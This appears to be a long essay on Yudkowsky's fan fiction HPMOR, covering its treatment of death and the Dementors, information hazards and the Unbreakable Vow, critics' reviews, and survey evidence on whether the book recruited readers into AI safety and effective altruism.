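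Harry asks his classmates what they saw under the Dementor's cloak. One saw a corpse that had been in water, another saw a tall dead man, and Neville Longbottom saw something half dissolved. Dumbledore, who fears the creature less, sees a thin, naked man who is only slightly painful to look at. When Harry's turn comes, he sees nothing under the cloak, because he has trained himself to notice when his mind is making something up and won't let it invent a figure.

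At the last moment Harry swaps the memory of the books for one of stars burning steadily in empty space. This holds the Dementor off for an instant, but then he gets angry with it, loses his focus on the memory and relives Voldemort's murder of his parents. Dumbledore carries him away, but the Dementor keeps feeding on him through the wand he dropped beside the cage. Hermione revives him with a kiss.

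In chapter 45, Harry realises that the reports of corpses, a rotting cloak and a corroding cage all suggest that a Dementor is death. An ordinary Patronus works because the happy thought keeps the caster from thinking about death, and it looks like an animal because animals don't know that they will die. Harry has never been able to keep death out of his mind, so the charm felt hollow to him.

Harry goes back to the cage and thinks about death directly. He imagines a future in which humanity has spread among the stars and ended death, and children weep when they learn that it once existed. His Patronus appears as a shining human being and destroys the Dementor, leaving an empty cloak. The HPMOR Wiki, a fan-written reference site, attributes the human shape to his wish to protect all of humanity.

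The scene is moving, but it can't settle the argument of chapter 39, because Yudkowsky decides what destroys a Dementor. He lets Dumbledore's acceptance of death hold the creature back for most of a day, though the effort exhausts him, but only Harry's refusal to accept death can destroy it. Yudkowsky shares Harry's sentiment, and signs off the novel by wishing his readers a long life and writing out the words of the Patronus charm in capitals.

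Rowling's books reach almost the opposite conclusion. In canon, Harry walks to Voldemort expecting to be killed so that others can live. Pottermore's *Chapter that made us fall in love with Harry Potter* contrasts this with the more usual heroism of facing death and surviving. After Voldemort strikes him down, Harry meets the dead Dumbledore, who tells him that the true master of death accepts that he must die. In Scholastic's American edition of the last book, *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows*, the epigraph from William Penn likens dying to friends crossing the seas. In both versions, the grave of Harry's parents carries a line from St Paul, "The last enemy that shall be destroyed is death". Hermione explains in canon that the line means living on after death, while Harry in HPMOR takes it as a task for his family. His reading fits the wish to transcend human limits that the writer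 Tara Isabella Burton finds in HPMOR.

The two Harrys disagree less about sacrifice than this suggests. Canon's Harry is brave because he is giving up something precious, and a person who considers death a terrible loss can still accept it to save someone else. But canon's Harry also talks with his dead parents on his way to Voldemort and with Dumbledore afterwards, so he has some evidence of an afterlife, while HPMOR's Harry has none he trusts.

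### A secret that disarms people

Harry won't tell the other wizards how he destroyed the Dementor. The ordinary Patronus relies on happy thoughts to keep death out of mind, so it fails once the caster understands that the Dementor is death. Unless they also come to share Harry's conviction that death can be beaten, they lose their only defence.

The Dementor's secret is an information hazard. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, defining it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The secret is an unusual example because it harms the person who learns it, so a conscientious teacher could leave a whole class defenceless by giving an accurate lesson.

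The danger of sharing the secret, then, depends on who hears it. A wizard who can't cast the ordinary charm loses nothing by hearing it, but a prison guard who depends on the charm could lose the ability to cast it. Harry's plans for Hermione at the end of the book fit this reasoning. She could never produce a Patronus, and having come back from the dead, she has good reason to believe that death can be defeated. Harry wants her to destroy all the Dementors in Azkaban, but he intends to test first whether she can cast the stronger spell. The prisoners go on suffering while he keeps the secret.

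Harry also uses information as a weapon in chapter 114, when he tells Voldemort that Dementors will hunt him wherever he goes. Voldemort works out how this could be true. Dementors respond to what people expect of them, so now that he expects them to hunt him, they will. Understanding the trick doesn't protect him, and he recognises at once how useful it could be against others.

### Merlin's ban and the patched world

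Most dangerous knowledge in HPMOR is dangerous because it lets people harm others. The Interdict of Merlin limits its spread by preventing wizards from learning powerful spells from books. The knowledge has to pass from one living mind to another, so a wizard who finds another's notes can't make sense of them. su3su2u1, who dislikes most of the novel, counts the Interdict among its clever reworkings of canon.

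Merlin's ban lets every teacher refuse a pupil, but it also means a spell is lost when the last person who knows it dies without passing it on. In chapter 23, Harry and Draco concluded that wizards were losing knowledge over the centuries. If they were right, the ban is partly responsible for the decline that frightened them.

Merlin allowed no exceptions to his Interdict. In HPMOR's *Chapter 119*, Harry inherits the Line of Merlin Unbroken, a stone rod that gives its holder access to things earlier holders have locked away. The rod can't override the Interdict, even for someone who seems sane, has sworn an Unbreakable Vow and honestly believes that the world will otherwise end. The Line rejects obviously unworthy heirs, but some day it will pass to someone with a flaw too subtle for it to detect.

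Harry understands Merlin's reasoning and still thinks, "Merlin, you idiot". A small risk adds up over many holders. If each has a 1% chance of using an override disastrously, the chance of getting through a hundred holders safely is 37%, and for five hundred it is below 1%. But this calculation leaves out the danger of having no override. If there is a 2% chance in each holder's time that only forbidden knowledge can save the world, the strict rule is riskier.

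Transfiguration has no such ban, so the school relies on rules. In chapter 15, Professor McGonagall forbids her pupils to turn anything into a liquid, a gas, or something that will go inside a person's body, because Transfiguration wears off. If someone drinks water made from wood, the water spreads through their body and then turns back into wood. These sensible rules protect people only while everyone who can cast the spell obeys them.

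In the 2025 interview with Gretta, Yudkowsky described a longer history behind these safeguards, which he calls the Nested Nerfing Hypothesis. To "nerf" something is gamers' slang for making it less powerful. The history goes roughly like this:

1. The universe begins as magical, and the laws of physics are themselves a spell that keeps most of the magic under control.
2. Conscious beings still have magic of their own, so somebody creates a "Muggle chromosome", which makes a person's brain use its magic to cancel itself.
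3. Mutations damage the chromosome and wizards appear again. The civilisation of Atlantis grows powerful and then erases itself from time.
4. Medieval wizards become dangerous in their turn, and Merlin imposes the Interdict. Wizards find ways round that too. Salazar Slytherin, another of the school's founders, leaves his secrets with a very long-lived serpent that can tell them to a later wizard.

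This reverses Harry's genetics from chapter 23, because magic is now the normal condition and being a Muggle is inherited. Yudkowsky says that his characters would eventually have come up with this history, not that he hid it in the text for readers to find. He also says that the only real explanation for the magic is that Rowling invented it for a children's book. Still, the history makes Merlin's hope for a world that would last for eons look optimistic, because in it every earlier safeguard has failed.

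### The Vow that Voldemort wanted

Several prophecies in HPMOR foretell that Harry will tear apart the stars and end the world. In a letter that Harry reads in chapter 119, Dumbledore explains that he once listened to every prophecy on record and found a growing number that foretold destruction. He did his best to prevent the other possible causes, but he spared Harry because the prophecies had him ending the world and tearing apart the stars, but never ending life or tearing apart the people.

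Dumbledore then did whatever the prophecies seemed to require, often without knowing why. He made sure that Voldemort learned of the prophecy that led Voldemort to murder Harry's parents. He also smashed a rock on Harry's windowsill when Harry was six. Harry finds a cheerful interpretation of the prophecy about the stars. He regards stars as useful raw material that has unfortunately caught fire, so he thinks a civilisation able to take them apart would have done rather well.

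Such loopholes don't reassure Voldemort, who means to live forever and needs the world to survive. He decides to kill Harry, but first, in chapter 113, he makes him swear an Unbreakable Vow in case the killing fails. Harry swears not to destroy the world by any act of his own and to take no chances of doing so. If forced, he may choose a lesser destruction over a greater one. He may set the Vow aside only if he believes that the Vow itself is leading to the end of the world, and Hermione agrees after he has honestly told her everything.

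Ordinary precommitment depends on a person's will or reputation, but the Vow makes Harry unable to break his word. Whoever demands the Vow gives up the possibility of coming to trust the person who swears it, and a third wizard permanently gives up some magic to bind it.

Harry tests the Vow's terms minutes later, while stalling for time in chapter 114. The Vow forbids him to think up ways of destroying the world, because Voldemort's servants might steal the idea from his mind. It doesn't oblige him to do anything, so he can refuse to share a warning. He can also threaten to set off an antimatter explosion, because he has estimated its size and is "reasonably certain" that it wouldn't endanger the world. Voldemort protests that Harry can't be sure. Read literally, "no chances" would forbid almost everything, since hardly any act is free of risk, so the Vow depends on Harry's own judgement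 of which risks are real.

Harry's Unbreakable Vow stops him the next day. He has learned that the Philosopher's Stone can restore one person to health and youth every 234 seconds, or about 134,000 people a year, which he thinks is enough to save every wizard. But when he is about to propose ending the secrecy that hides magic from Muggles, so that wizards can heal them too, he can't move his lips.

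He then sees why. Six billion people would begin thinking creatively about magic, and some of their ideas would be lethal. They might transfigure antimatter, nuclear weapons or plague bacteria that multiply before the spell wears off. Someone who knew the names of the six quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, might try to create a cubic millimetre of up quarks alone. Harry doesn't know what that would do. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard, because the idea is dangerous even without detailed instructions.

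Waiting also kills people. About 50 million people a year were dying in the early 1990s. If magic could have saved all of them, a three-year delay would let 150 million people die, or 2.5% of Harry's six billion. If we count only people already alive, waiting is better when telling the Muggles has more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. Harry thinks this is close to certain, so waiting could be right even if his estimate is far too high. But he reaches the estimate in less than five minutes, and he doesn't consider whether wizards could heal Muggles in secret.

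In chapter 122, Harry decides that the Vow exists to protect everyone from his "current stupidity". Without it, he thinks, his wish to save people quickly would have led him to explain the danger away, and the world would have ended. He may be too confident about that, since only the prophecies give him reason to think disaster would have followed. The Vow stopped him because he already half knew there was a risk, so it protects well against self-deception but poorly against ignorance. If he had never heard of quarks or antimatter, he might have been able to finish his sentence.

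Voldemort is an ironic but logical source for this safeguard. Harry's friends know that he means well, and his good intentions are part of the problem. Voldemort ignores those intentions and considers only what Harry might do. Harry suspects that the prophecies steered the two of them into exactly the conflict that would produce the Vow.

This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the book's enthusiasm for open science. Robert Wood could expose the imaginary N-rays because Blondlot let him visit the laboratory. Nobody can correct Harry's fears about up quarks without first hearing the idea, and the experiment that would settle the matter may destroy the world. Harry learned from the glowing bats to run the quickest test that could prove him wrong, which is excellent advice when a failed test only takes an afternoon but terrible advice when the first failure could be fatal. Yudkowsky has built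 a world in which a clever child can cause such a disaster, which makes secrecy much easier to defend there than in most real laboratories.

Harry tells Hermione that he will explain the whole story once she has learned to shield her mind, but that she must swear a Vow of her own before he can tell her the most dangerous parts. She agrees at once, since she doesn't want to destroy the world either. His best friend will then be the only person who reviews his most dangerous ideas.

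## Readers, critics and recruits

Readers commented on each chapter of HPMOR as Yudkowsky published it, and by 2019 it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on FanFiction.Net. They disagreed about the story from early on. In The Atlantic in 2011, Daniel Snyder described an uproar on fan fiction message boards, where some people thought its treatment of canon was blasphemous and others thought it was brilliant.

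The science fiction novelist David Brin called the story "subtle and dramatic and stimulating". William Baude, an American law professor, wrote in The Washington Post in 2014 that it was the best Harry Potter book ever written. When it ended a year later, he counted it among his favourite books of the millennium. David Whelan also wrote warmly about it in Vice in 2015, but wondered whether it was an academic exercise or a way of promoting a belief system.

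The book had less success with prizes. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Author's Note 119*, asked readers to nominate it for the 2016 Hugo Award for best novel, a major science fiction prize, but it did not reach the shortlist. A fan-made audiobook was a finalist in 2012 and 2015 for the Parsec Awards, which are for podcasts.

### A know-it-all hero

Amanda Silberling, writing in TechCrunch in 2023, found the story "admittedly entertaining" but also "really tedious". She compared Harry to Sheldon Cooper, the child prodigy of the television comedy *Young Sheldon*. The reviewer su3su2u1, who also objected to Harry's methods and physics, gave the book 1.5 stars out of five. He or she praised the pace of the action scenes but complained that there were too few of them between long, stilted conversations in which characters try to manipulate each other.

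su3su2u1 also complains that nothing in the plot has lasting consequences. Harry takes on a huge debt to save Hermione from Azkaban, and Dumbledore warns him that this is a disaster. Within weeks Hermione is dead and Lucius Malfoy has cancelled the debt. When Professor McGonagall restricts Harry's use of his Time-Turner, he finds another pupil who will carry messages back in time for a small fee. These are fair examples, but su3su2u1 goes too far in saying the same of Hermione's death. Harry helps Voldemort get the Philosopher's Stone because Voldemort promises to revive her, and this leads to the confrontation in the graveyard.

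The review also accuses the book of "nerd elitism". Harry dismisses Ron Weasley, his best friend in Rowling's books, as useless and thinks of some people as background characters in a computer game. Yudkowsky intended Harry's arrogance as a flaw, and Neville Longbottom earns respect by becoming braver rather than cleverer. But Ron never gets a chance to prove Harry wrong, so a reader could easily take the insult as the author's opinion.

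su3su2u1 thinks the book treats Hermione badly too. Her society of schoolgirl heroes gets into trouble fighting bullies, and Harry and Quirrell have to rescue it. Harry and Dumbledore then discuss whether they should have let the girls try. By the end she is almost indestructible, and su3su2u1 expects her to spend her time as Harry's lab assistant. That undersells her, since Harry hopes she will destroy the Dementors of Azkaban, which is as heroic a task as the book has to offer. Still, it is Harry who chooses the task for her.

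In a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton writes that the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts, hopes to transcend human limits and reshape the world. Burton reads Harry's ambition to understand magic and become a god as an expression of that hope. This reading fits Harry's plans for the stars, but it fits the ending less well, because Harry finishes the book grateful for a Vow that limits what he can do.

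### Was it written to recruit?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. His warning drew attention to the people who had been saying so for years. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes the rationalist community as a subculture whose alumni now staff AI companies and safety institutes. Duncan lists among its strange features "a Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline", workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. A month later Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, contemptuously called Yudkowsky a "fan fiction author".

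We learn nothing about the novel from its place on a list with deaths and coercion. Gyges gives better evidence that Yudkowsky has been influential, though neither example involves HPMOR. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited him with getting many people interested in advanced AI. Duncan's phrase is more useful because we can check its claim about the book.

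In a 2015 note, Yudkowsky advertised for an executive and for mathematicians to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had co-founded, which by then was working on how to make advanced AI safe. He also remarked that it would be hard to explain briefly why a Harry Potter story "would be a good way to recruit" competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

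The novel's website also had a page promoting the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, and Yudkowsky used the book to ask for donations to it. On *More Info*, he tells readers who have learned something from a story to repay the favour by blogging about it or telling their friends. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, now maintains the novel's website. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI, and CFAR still runs workshops.

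James Miller, an economist at Smith College, had already described the strategy that Duncan criticises in 2026, but he meant it mostly as a compliment. In his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, he called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" for a belief that sounds like pseudoscience, that advanced AI might bring about an apocalypse, because lessons in rationality could get readers past their first scepticism. He also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant", because Yudkowsky assumed that people who became more rational would come to agree with him. But Miller thought Yudkowsky was right and had given money to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

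Some readers donated. After reading the comments on one chapter, su3su2u1 wanted to talk several commenters out of "a poor financial decision", arguing that most of the money would pay for blog posts and fan fiction. According to the review, MIRI had published fewer peer-reviewed papers in over a decade than an average physics student does during a doctorate. This criticism is of MIRI's work at the time, not the novel, but the comments suggest that the appeals were reaching people.

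It is less clear whether Yudkowsky began the book to recruit people. He told Vice that the plot came to him unbidden, and in the 2015 note he recalls treating it at first as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". He wrote 365,000 words in nine months while working on other things. He made the remark about the Olympiad five years after the first chapter, so it is better evidence of how he saw the book in 2015 than of why he started it. He also thought his fiction had harmed the public image of the projects he was associated with, which fits poorly with the idea that the book was a marketing campaign.

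The critics of 2026 are right that one of the things he wanted was mathematicians for AI research. None of this was secret, since his pen name was the name of the community's website, but a teenager starting a story about a school of magic has no particular reason to expect its author to have that aim.

### Copies for olympiad winners

In July 2018 Mikhail Samin, a former head of Russia's Pastafarian Church, a parody religion, began raising money to print the Russian translation in three volumes. He asked for 1.086 million roubles, about $17,000, and reached the goal within 30 hours. By the end of September, 7,278 people had contributed 11.4 million roubles, about $175,000. Samin had planned to print 1,000 copies but printed about 21,000. He could not sell them because of copyright, so he had to give them away or send them to backers. Rowling and her agents had already refused the publisher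 Eksmo permission for a commercial edition.

Most of the copies went to people who had paid for them, which shows how popular the book was in Russia but not that it recruited anyone. Samin also sent more than 2,000 copies to libraries and other copies to winners of academic olympiads.

A separate plan for olympiad prizes caused an argument among effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. In the *April 2019* report of the Long-Term Future Fund, which aims to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the fund's managers recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin. He wanted to give HPMOR to competitors at two mathematics olympiads, the 2019 European Girls' Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Olympiad in St Petersburg. With 650 recipients, the grant would have come to about $43 each. The fund never paid it, because a private donor covered the cost while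 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the grant, was still deciding.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who made the case for the grant, said that a substantial number of the leading people in his community had joined it after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the fund's managers. He also argued that the book lets readers watch someone form a hypothesis, make a prediction and give up the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Olympiad competitors are very able, and young enough that a book might change what they do with their lives. Habryka's main reservation was that he did not know Yagudin or his team.

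The experience Habryka cites is less persuasive than it sounds. Managers who joined because of the novel are likely to think well of it, and they meet other people it brought in far more often than they meet readers who enjoyed it but never got involved.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the grant fell well short of the movement's standards of evidence. For attracting people to effective altruism, the critic argued, books about the subject were cheaper and more relevant, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. The critic also questioned the grant as a way to teach reasoning, since winners of a mathematics olympiad seemed to need that less than almost anyone. Another commenter, Terzic, thought the fund had underestimated the risk to its reputation and could reach the same students for less than the cost of 2,000 printed pages.

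Habryka replied that the organisers had read HPMOR and wanted to give it as a prize, and that they would not have handed out material promoting a movement. He also thought it would be wrong to press school pupils to join one. He wanted them to think better, and to think about the long-term future. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion of cheaper books, since the organisers would probably have refused them, but it weakens his first argument. People who join a community after reading a novel are evidence that the novel recruits, but the grant's stated purpose was now to improve the pupils' thinking. His only evidence that the book would do this was his own judgement of it and of the students he had met.

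The pandemic kept the 2020 competitors at home, and Samin has said most of the money should therefore have been returned. He also denies the fund's statement that Yagudin was coordinating with the team behind the Russian edition.

Samin (2025) was more open about wanting recruits. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, he reported that he could email 1,500 current and former students who had received printed copies after winning olympiads in mathematics, computing or the sciences. More than 60 had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Neither he nor the other Russian-speaking effective altruists had time to persuade the most promising of the 1,500 to work on AI safety, so he hoped someone else would. By then they had sent only one email, about a fellowship for talented teenagers, to some of those still at school. A couple of them became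 fellows.

The idea has spread beyond Russia. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a proposal to distribute HPMOR to students in Bangalore, on the grounds that a surprising number of people find the rationalist and effective altruist communities through it. The entry mentions a calculation that giving away copies is extremely cost-effective, but doesn't include its source or method.

### How many people did it bring in?

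Some people say the book helped lead them to their careers. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad replied to Samin's post on the Effective Altruism Forum that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of why they went into AI safety. Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of the novel. But another medallist saw no value in sending the book to potential researchers. In the Long-Term Future Fund's explanation of a grant to MIRI, Habryka listed HPMOR, LessWrong, the Sequences, CFAR and two other works among the main reasons that a community concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) exists.

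These are the opinions of people close to the events, and none includes a number. Several surveys have covered how people became involved. LessWrong surveyed its users. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* is one of a series in which effective altruists report where they first heard of the movement. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of this work, surveyed people who were doing or considering work on humanity's long-term future.

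| Survey | People | Question | What it shows about HPMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | 1,636 | What referred you to the site? | 400 people, or 24.4% |
| Effective altruism survey, 2020 | 2,137 | Where did you first hear of effective altruism? | Counted under LessWrong, which had 9.6% in all |
| *EA Survey 2022* | Over 3,500 | The same | The most-mentioned book after those of Peter Singer and William MacAskill; books, articles and blogs had 13.1% together |
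| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 | How did you first learn of effective altruism or related ideas? | A somewhat larger share than in the 2020 effective altruism survey |

The LessWrong figure is the most striking, since a quarter of the respondents had found the site through a single work of fiction. But of the 912 respondents who had read every chapter published by then, at least 512 had arrived some other way, so much of the book's popularity on LessWrong came from people it had not brought there.

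A reader who analysed the previous year's survey of 1,195 people found that those referred by HPMOR were younger than the rest and more likely to be students. They also had less karma, the points that users award each other for posts and comments, even after allowing for how long they had been taking part.

Little evidence shows whether the share stayed at a quarter. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 3,083 people answered the LessWrong survey in 2016, but only 61 did in 2020 and 186 in 2022. With so few respondents, a change in the share could reflect who happened to see the survey. *2023 survey results* (2024) reports that the number partially recovered to 558.

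The share among effective altruists is much smaller. If HPMOR came behind both Singer and MacAskill in 2022, and the people who named a book were typical of the books, articles and blogs group, it accounted for at most a third of that group, or about 4% of respondents. Some readers may have ticked LessWrong instead, as they did in 2020. But the share introduced to effective altruism by LessWrong has also fallen, from 39.1% of respondents in the 2014 survey to fewer than 10% in 2024, as the movement gained university groups, podcasts and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

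Open Philanthropy's survey covered the group closest to the one Yudkowsky wanted to reach. The foundation asked advisers for names and chose respondents it expected to do a lot of good. A somewhat larger share of them than of the wider movement had come from HPMOR and LessWrong, so the book may matter more for committed researchers than the broad surveys suggest. The difference could also be due to timing, since half of the respondents had first met these ideas by 2015, when HPMOR was still appearing and newer introductions, such as podcasts, were rare.

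All of these surveys leave out people who read the book but never joined the community. Habryka estimated that hundreds of thousands had read it. If 200,000 had done so by 2013, the 400 who reported coming to LessWrong that way would be one reader in 500. The true rate must be higher, because not every user took the survey, but a book can be important to a small community even if very few of its readers join. The surveys also miss anyone who joined because of the novel and later left.

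Another difficulty is that people have many influences. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents to name up to four things that had most increased their positive impact on the world. About half of the 867 answers, including supportive families and an open mind, had no clear connection with effective altruism or related ideas. It also asked people to rate 34 specific organisations, works and meeting places, and none received more than 10% of the total credit. A book that first introduces someone to these ideas may influence their career much less than a later job, friend or grant.

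Many of these readers might have found LessWrong anyway. If half of the 400 would have done so within a few years, the novel brought in about 12% of the 2013 respondents, not 24%. Nobody knows the right fraction, and asking people doesn't reveal it, because they can only guess what they would have done without the book.

The same problem affects how researchers sort the answers. The researcher who classified the answers to Open Philanthropy's survey credited HPMOR, rather than the friend, when someone read it at a friend's casual suggestion and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong. The researcher reasoned that anyone could have played the friend's part, while "HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but conceded that the distinction might be a mistake, since the friend could have recommended the Sequences instead.
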